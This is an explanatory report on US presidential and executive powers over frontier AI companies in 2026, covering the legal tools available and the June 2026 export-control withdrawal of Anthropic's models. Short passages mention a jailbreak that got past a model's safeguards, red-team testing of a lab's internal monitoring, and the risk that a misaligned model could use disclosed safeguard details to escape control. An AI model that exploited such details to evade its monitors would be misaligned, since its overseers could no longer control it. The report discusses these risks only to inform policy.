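# Government control of frontier AI projects: security, leaks and the power to shut them down

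## What is a frontier AI project, and who in government deals with it?

A frontier AI project consists of the people, computers, data and models that a company or state uses to build the most capable AI systems of the day. In the United States, a handful of private companies run such projects, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The federal government owns none of these companies, but it buys from them, tests some of their models and controls exports of advanced technology. During 2026 it also began to intervene in which models they may offer and to whom. A president's ability to guard, hide or stop such a project depends on the law, what the project consists of, which parts of it an order can reach, and which officials would give the order.

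### The parts of a project

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, code and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who copies the finished weights and has enough computing power can run the model, and the company cannot recover the copy.

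Besides the weights, a frontier AI project has training methods, which include how the company selects its data, how it sets up a training run, and what it tried and gave up. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call these algorithmic secrets and count them, with weights and computing power, among the assets a country must protect if it wants to keep a lead in AI. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI, and in May 2025 they judged the protection of algorithmic secrets poor. Securing files can't stop employees from remembering these methods and taking that knowledge elsewhere, so the researchers and engineers are themselves a security concern. Some of them are foreign nationals, which matters under export law.

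A project's chips sit in data centres, and AI companies rent much of that capacity from cloud suppliers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Data centres are too large to steal, but they are the easiest part of a project to switch off, because the supplier can end the company's access or the operator can cut the power. The weights then sit unused on a disk. A thief, however, can copy the weights in full, perhaps without the company noticing, and an order to shut down the company's computers doesn't affect the stolen copy. Insiders who leak to journalists usually pass on information, such as a memo, a test result or the existence of a certain model, rather than weights or chips. Such a leak may do no technical harm, but nobody can make the information secret again.

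In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts which security work mattered most. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. Gekker and colleagues argue for government involvement because a few private labs face attackers with the resources of a state, which no company can hold off alone. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from the advice. An earlier study by the research institute RAND, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, likewise found that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. RAND researchers contributed to both that study and *AI Security Priorities*,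 so the two are only partly independent.

### Three things an order might stop

An order to "stop" a project could end public access to the model, forbid the company's own staff from using it, or forbid further training so that no stronger successor appears. A withdrawal ends only public access, so the developer can keep using and training the model, while a halt does all three.

Outsiders see almost nothing of how AI companies use their own models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. These systems often have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. Companies run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model write experimental code or start training runs. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose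 About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), models inside the labs do AI research and engineering, generate training data and evaluate other models. Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development, and the company estimated that a preview version gave them an average fourfold gain in productivity.

A company may also use a model only internally and never release it, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what labs would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep the models internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models derived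 from it. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence, but labs would have a commercial reason to keep such a model, since one that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot use or copy it.

A withdrawal can therefore take a lesser model off the market and leave the strongest one running. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of public release, because the models a company uses today help to build the ones it sells later. Compliance is also harder to check for internal work, because nobody outside the company can readily tell whether a training run has stopped, whereas millions of users notice within minutes when a public model disappears. The penalties in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, would not cover internal use either, since they would apply only when a company releases a system externally.

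In practice, public access, internal use and training are hard to separate. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive behind the June 2026 withdrawal barred all foreign nationals from two models, including the company's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as public access. Where models write the training code and generate the data, a ban on internal use would slow training even if training remained lawful.

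### From independent company to state project

Governments can control AI development to very different degrees. At the low end, an independent company obeys the same laws as any other firm and decides for itself what to train, what to release and whom to tell. As recently as September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse described American AI development as a private affair with very little government oversight.

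A company under informal pressure formally has the same rights. Officials ask it to delay or restrict a model, and it complies because refusing might lose it contracts or goodwill, or lead to a formal order. For example, OpenAI had not planned to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, but at the White House's request it limited access to a small set of organisations that the White House had vetted (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In a leaked memo, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a departure from the company's preferred method.

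A cleared defence contractor does some of its work under contract to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. The staff on that work hold security clearances, which are permission from the executive branch to see classified information. The contract governs who may enter, what they may disclose and who inspects. Shareholders still own the firm, but the government can respond to a breach by cancelling the contract or revoking the clearance.

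In a government-run project, the state decides what to build. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and, by Barnett and Scher's figures, cost about half a percent of national output in its peak years. A state could set up such a project by nationalising companies, founding its own laboratory or partnering with private ones. A president could stop the project simply by instructing a subordinate, but it would be hard for anyone else to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is wise, but proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding power over decisions such as training a new model. The proposal would also give technical staff, as well as leaders, the means to trigger a pause.

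In December 2026 the leading American developers are companies that face informal pressure and do some defence work. Few federal rules are compulsory for them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to show certain models to the government before release but states that it creates no compulsory licence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that six companies signed a one-page White House accord in September promising audits and board oversight, an approach the president called "self-policing". Defence use is growing. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*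 (2026).

"Informal" may be too mild a word. The Commerce Department imposed the June export controls after Anthropic refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily, and Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the result as effectively a licensing regime. The department lifted the controls later that month, and no general licence requirement followed. But it reserved the right to revisit the matter, and every developer now has reason to suspect that refusing a request could lead to an order.

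### Who answers to the president

The US constitution divides federal power between Congress, the president and the courts, and leaves many other powers to the states. The bodies in the table belong to the executive branch, which the president leads. The president chooses and can dismiss their heads.

| Body | Its part in frontier AI |
|---|---|
| White House staff | The chief of staff, the national cyber director and the science adviser counsel the president and coordinate the departments |
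| Commerce Department | Licenses exports of sensitive technology; contains the standards institute NIST and the AI testing centre CAISI |
| Treasury Department | Leads a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws |
| Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks through its cyber agency, CISA |
| Pentagon (the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War) | Buys AI systems and uses them for military purposes |
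| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts communications and protects military networks as part of the Pentagon; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Director of national intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies; the present director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy |

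Several names changed in the autumn of 2026, after the president ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its programmes stayed the same, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). CAISI is now officially CAISSI, though the older name is still more familiar.

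CAISI is the body closest to a public safety tester, but it is weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government dismissed a new director within days of hiring him, and his successor resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the president or the industry.

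These officials all answer to one president, but they don't always agree. In June, Axios reported a feud between the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury was too involved in AI, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who thought Cairncross was too slow. Policy on a given model can depend on who has influence with the president at the time.

Congress, the courts and the states take no orders from the president. Congress writes the laws, approves spending and can question officials. A newly elected Congress sits from January 2027. The president nominates federal judges but cannot dismiss them. Once somebody has brought a case, judges can issue injunctions, which order someone to do or stop doing something. States have their own legislatures and prosecutors, and California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. Congress designed the Federal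 Trade Commission, a consumer and competition regulator, to be somewhat independent of the White House, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### Secrecy against spies and secrecy against overseers

All these outside bodies depend heavily on what companies and agencies tell them, but there are good reasons to tell them little. A detailed account of a lab's safeguards would help a thief plan around them. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could use the same details to escape control. The Congressional Research Service warns that even disclosure to the government is risky, because a store of sensitive model details in federal systems would attract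 attackers.

But secrecy also shuts out people who might catch mistakes. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Nobody outside government has comparable access to the NSA's classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert checks either step. The executive has also withheld material that might have been public. It finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

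Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public general summaries and passing sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors over secure channels. The Federation of American Scientists suggests government-funded research centres as outside assessors, because they already have secure premises and take no money from the developers they would assess. This seems workable for ordinary trade secrets but is harder for classified information, because an assessor needs a security clearance to read it, and the executive can grant or revoke that clearance.

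## What powers does a president have over an AI company without a new law?

In April 1952, during the Korean War and with a steel strike about to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judges still use the case to test a president's orders to private industry, and they would use it to test an order to an AI company.

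Justice Robert Jackson, one of the six, set out the test in a separate opinion. It depends on what Congress has done. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation is at his strongest, because he has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain. A president who acts against the will of Congress is at his weakest and can rely only on powers that the constitution gives him alone. Truman was in this last position. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle strikes and had decided against it. Two other statutes did permit seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

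Later courts have treated Jackson's categories as points on a scale. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. No statute gave him that exact power, but the Court upheld the action partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

No federal statute specifically lets a president license AI models or shut one down. A president who wants to do either must use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the strength of the order depends on how well it fits their wording. A president needs no statute to ask a company to do something.

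### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to steer industry during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used it to respond to COVID-19, Biden also used it for clean energy, and the second Trump administration has used it to raise mineral and energy production. An order that fits the Act has Congress's backing, so it falls in the category where Jackson considered presidential power strongest.

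Under the Act's best-known power, an agency can give a priority rating to an order that the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. A company capable of the work must accept the order and fill it before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. "National defense" in the Act includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so a model that can break into power grids or hospital networks would probably qualify.

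In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use this power on Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued that whether such an order was legal would depend on exactly what the government demanded, and that the Act's ambiguities helped both sides.

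The Act lets the government compel a company to accept an order, but Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without Anthropic's limits on its use, the company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. If the Pentagon instead wanted the model retrained without safeguards, Anthropic could answer that it does not supply such a product, which the rules also accept as a ground for refusal. The government would reply that Anthropic was plainly capable of making one. No court has settled the point, because the administration never issued the order and instead punished Anthropic by other means when the deadline passed.

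Priority orders make a company do more work for the government, so they are a poor way to stop a project. The Act's power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" is better suited to that. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can forbid a company from doing something, or limit how much of a resource goes to a particular use. A president could try to cap the computing power that data centres devote to training. In April 2020 the first Trump administration used allocation to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. That finding would be hard to make if the aim was to halt a dangerous training run rather than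 to obtain chips for the military.

The Act also lets the government demand information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used this power to make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations report their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that Congress had intended the power for surveys of industrial capacity, not permanent oversight of one technology. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a court had ruled on that objection. The government can use this power to learn what a company is building, but not to forbid the work.

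The Act's general power to take property lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to Nicastro's (2024) testimony to Congress. A president could not cite it to seize a data centre, and a court might well take the lapse as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to have this power. The Selective Service Act still allows the president to seize plants that refuse orders for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, but that wording fits physical goods such as steel better than software.

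Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. A law of December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On 2 September the president signed a stopgap spending law that runs until 11 December, as the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reported. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Act alongside other extensions that end on 11 December. The Act therefore appears to be in force in early December 2026, with only days left unless Congress renews it again. A House bill would renew it for five years.

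If the Act lapsed, its terms would still require companies to carry out contracts made before the expiry date, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse*. An agency that placed a priority order on 10 December could therefore probably hold the company to it after the lapse, but could not make the company accept a new one.

A few provisions of the Defense Production Act never expire. One lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Trump invoked it in June 2026 to bring weapons makers together over munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In principle, AI companies could use it to agree on a joint pause, which competition law might otherwise forbid. A president could not use it against a company that declined to join.

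### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. To use it, the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

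A president could base such a declaration on a foreign state's theft of model weights or foreign hackers' use of an American model. A fear that an American model might escape its developer's control would be a weaker basis, because the threat would come from inside the country. The foreign-property condition also limits the power. A president could forbid a company to serve customers in a certain country or take money from a foreign fund, but would find it much harder to control an American company's training run on its own computers in Texas. However, the Treasury has long interpreted a foreign "interest" very broadly, and leading AI companies have foreign investors, so the condition might still be met.

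Congress also put an exception into IEEPA for "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and news feeds. A president cannot use the Act to regulate their import or export, directly or indirectly, whatever their format. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, largely because users' videos were informational materials. The government succeeded only after Congress passed a law on TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld.

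An AI company would argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials, and perhaps that the weights are too. The argument is stronger for the answers, which are text and images that people read and look at. A weights file is closer to a machine part, and the government would say it is restricting a capability. The exception leaves out some material, including material covered by the espionage laws, and it does not apply to export controls, which rest on a separate statute.

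On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used the law's power to "regulate" imports to put tariffs on goods from most of the world. The Court held by six votes to three that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices in the majority added that a president who claims a power of such economic importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

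The ruling did not affect the powers that IEEPA spells out, such as blocking a foreign transaction, so an order of that kind would still have a firm legal basis. A president who relied on the word "regulate" to create a licensing system for AI models would have a much weaker case, since the majority refused to read that word as covering tariffs.

### Contracts and shares

The government is also a customer, so it can set terms or stop buying. On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline ran out, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth separately announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a move to exclude its services as a danger to defence. Days earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to compel Anthropic to provide those services on the grounds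 that they were vital to defence.

Contracts give a president wide discretion because the government can usually cancel them for its own convenience, and other companies notice when it does. The Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that, at the time of the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic was the last major AI developer that had not supplied its technology to a new internal military network. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified systems shortly afterwards. But losing a contract costs a company money without stopping it from training or selling models, and a company with enough other customers can accept the loss, as Anthropic did. Presidents also have trouble using contracts to govern a supplier's whole business. Several courts blocked Biden's attempt to require COVID-19 vaccination at federal contractors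 because the procurement statute he cited did not authorize it.

The government could gain influence over a company by owning shares in it. For AI developers this is only a proposal, but the second Trump administration has taken stakes in companies in other industries. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mainly with grants that Congress had already approved for chip manufacturing. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gave it little formal control.

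A "golden share", which carries special veto rights whatever its size, would be more useful to a president who wanted to stop something. The administration obtained one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of approving a Japanese takeover. The company now needs the president's consent to close certain plants or move its headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could include a veto over training runs or releases. The government could demand the US Steel share only because federal law let the president block the foreign purchase. An AI company not being sold to a foreign buyer could refuse, and the government would need money from Congress to buy ordinary shares.

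### Executive Order 14409

The administration's main AI order, signed on 2 June 2026, uses none of these compulsory powers. Its opening cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute. The order instructs federal agencies, and its section on frontier models imposes duties only on them.

That section gave the agencies 60 days to build two things. One was the classified cyber test that the NSA's director uses to decide, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that this leaves the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the standards institute NIST.

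The other was a voluntary framework for developers. The order, as published in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Public release comes after the partners' early access, so ordinary customers may wait longer than a month. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

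Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq (2026), which described the cut as a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation. The analysis also noted that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Participating companies may get closer help from the security agencies, but the Congressional Research Service warned that they may also face more searching questions about their models' design, training data and test results.

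The order's clause against any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" limits only what agencies may do under the section on frontier models. Another part of the order preserves every power that agencies already have by statute. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic's models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, without breaching its text. A company could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no rights against the government. The president can also change or revoke the order at any time.

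### From voluntary testing to the accord

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, and limited its release as the White House had asked. Altman publicly called this "bad news" and promised to work with officials towards general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, treats this report as the moment when government approval of releases became a practice.

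The restriction lasted less than two weeks and applied only to outside access. As OpenAI described it, the request did not require the company to stop using the model internally or training its successor. Officials cited no statute and did not need to, because OpenAI agreed to the request.

In July CNBC reported that the government would also decide who could have early access to the strongest cyber models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the users of its Mythos model through its Project Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. According to CNBC's two anonymous sources, both companies would now need explicit government approval for their partner lists. One of them said the White House would exercise this control through Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, as The Next Web recounted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.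 Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to help select partners, but requiring its approval would go well beyond that.

Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 statute that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and Congress has extended that statute only into early December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups warned in July that the programme would be at risk if the protections lapsed.

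The government also influences developers as a buyer. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) directed national security agencies to make advanced models widely available to their staff. Such a memorandum binds officials, not companies, so it affects AI developers through demand. The more the agencies depend on a developer's models, the more business the developer can lose in a dispute with the president, though a sudden break would also hurt the agencies.

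On 29 September the administration turned to written promises from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The companies acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the leaders of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

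Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court. It appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Each company can choose who examines it and largely decide what the examination covers. The accord also gives the president no right to stop a model that fails.

In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's dealings with the AI industry. Besides Clayton and Ferguson, its leaders include officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned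 a study from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models. Clayton has authority over intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, but creating a task force does not give its members new powers over companies.

The Force met the six signatories on 3 December and set the accord's first dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026,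 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

### Is this licensing without a law?

The Center for American Progress argues that the president now determines what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Congress authorised none of this, and the administration has kept its finished testing framework private. The think tank worries in particular about favouritism. A president could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which his family had invested release its own. These examples are hypothetical, but nothing in Executive Order 14409 rules them out.

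The White House replies that companies make their own release decisions. An official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. This is an accurate description of the law. A licensing system would make it illegal to release a model without permission, and no general rule forbids a developer from releasing a model that the NSA has never seen. If OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, it would not have broken any federal licensing law.

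The reply is less convincing as an account of that month's events. Two weeks after Anthropic's refusal had ended in export controls, OpenAI complied with the request it had received. Nobody outside the company can prove that fear was the reason, and OpenAI may have had its own security concerns or wanted good relations with the administration. But any sensible board would have considered what had happened to Anthropic.

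The Center for American Progress stretches its evidence when it writes of control over frontier models in general. The public record consists of one company's models under export controls, one other model that its developer delayed at the government's request, and a report, based on two anonymous sources, about partner lists. This is enough to establish strong pressure on two companies in the summer of 2026, but not that every developer must now get approval for every release. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

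Some critics on the president's side object for commercial reasons. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote in July that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules." He complained that American rules were slowing American companies while the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that matched GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark.

Informal approval can be worse for a company than a formal licence. An applicant who is denied a licence can challenge the decision, usually using published criteria. A company that agrees to a request has neither a decision to challenge nor criteria to cite, and courts have little to test against *Youngstown*. But informal approval also lasts only as long as companies would rather agree than fight the president. Once a company refuses, the government has to choose a legal power and defend it. When Anthropic refused in June, the administration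 chose export controls, which it could impose on a single company by letter.

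## What happened when the US government had two AI models withdrawn in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, and by 10 pm Anthropic had switched them off for all customers worldwide.

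### From Amazon's report to the withdrawal

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Some weeks earlier, they had approved its list of 111 organisations that were to receive early access to Mythos. About 50 more organisations then got access, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, which relies on two anonymous White House officials, reports that the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls even then, but others in the administration urged caution.

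The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other labs' models.

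The next day officials demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or take the models down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and argued that they had misunderstood the finding, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which draws on Politico's reporting. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

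The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking claimed that the company at first refused to do anything because it saw no real problem. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can offer to work on a flaw while refusing to withdraw the product.

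Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Amodei realised this would force the models offline and rang Lutnick, who said that was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everybody, including American customers.

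### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies this power through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and every exporter has to check it.

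In an "is informed" letter, the bureau instead tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement binds the company immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person in the world.

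It cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is part of the export regulations and lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

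The letter covered taking the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The law calls this last kind of release a "deemed export" because it treats it as an export to the person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's website, and the licence requirement would last until the bureau changed or withdrew it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the controls were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

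Neither provision fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, and a Canadian programmer or a British hospital has no obvious connection with it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

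The emerging-technology provision is broader, but Congress set required steps for using it, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed these steps and, if not, on what basis he had skipped them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The department had acted a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, which left no time for public notice.

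### Was using the model an export?

Even a correctly issued letter can only require a licence for something that counts as an export. The 2018 Act controls "technology", which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Model weights come closest to this definition, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export law.

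In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The June 2026 letter did not revive it. The letter named the models themselves as the controlled items and did not mention weights. Mayer Brown also pointed out that the department never identified the other item that the models were supposedly necessary to develop or use.

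A control on weights would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer. To cut off customers, the department had to treat this exchange as a "release" of the model.

The bureau's earlier guidance supports the opposite view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The essay says it is "a considerable stretch" to call a chatbot's reply a release of the model.

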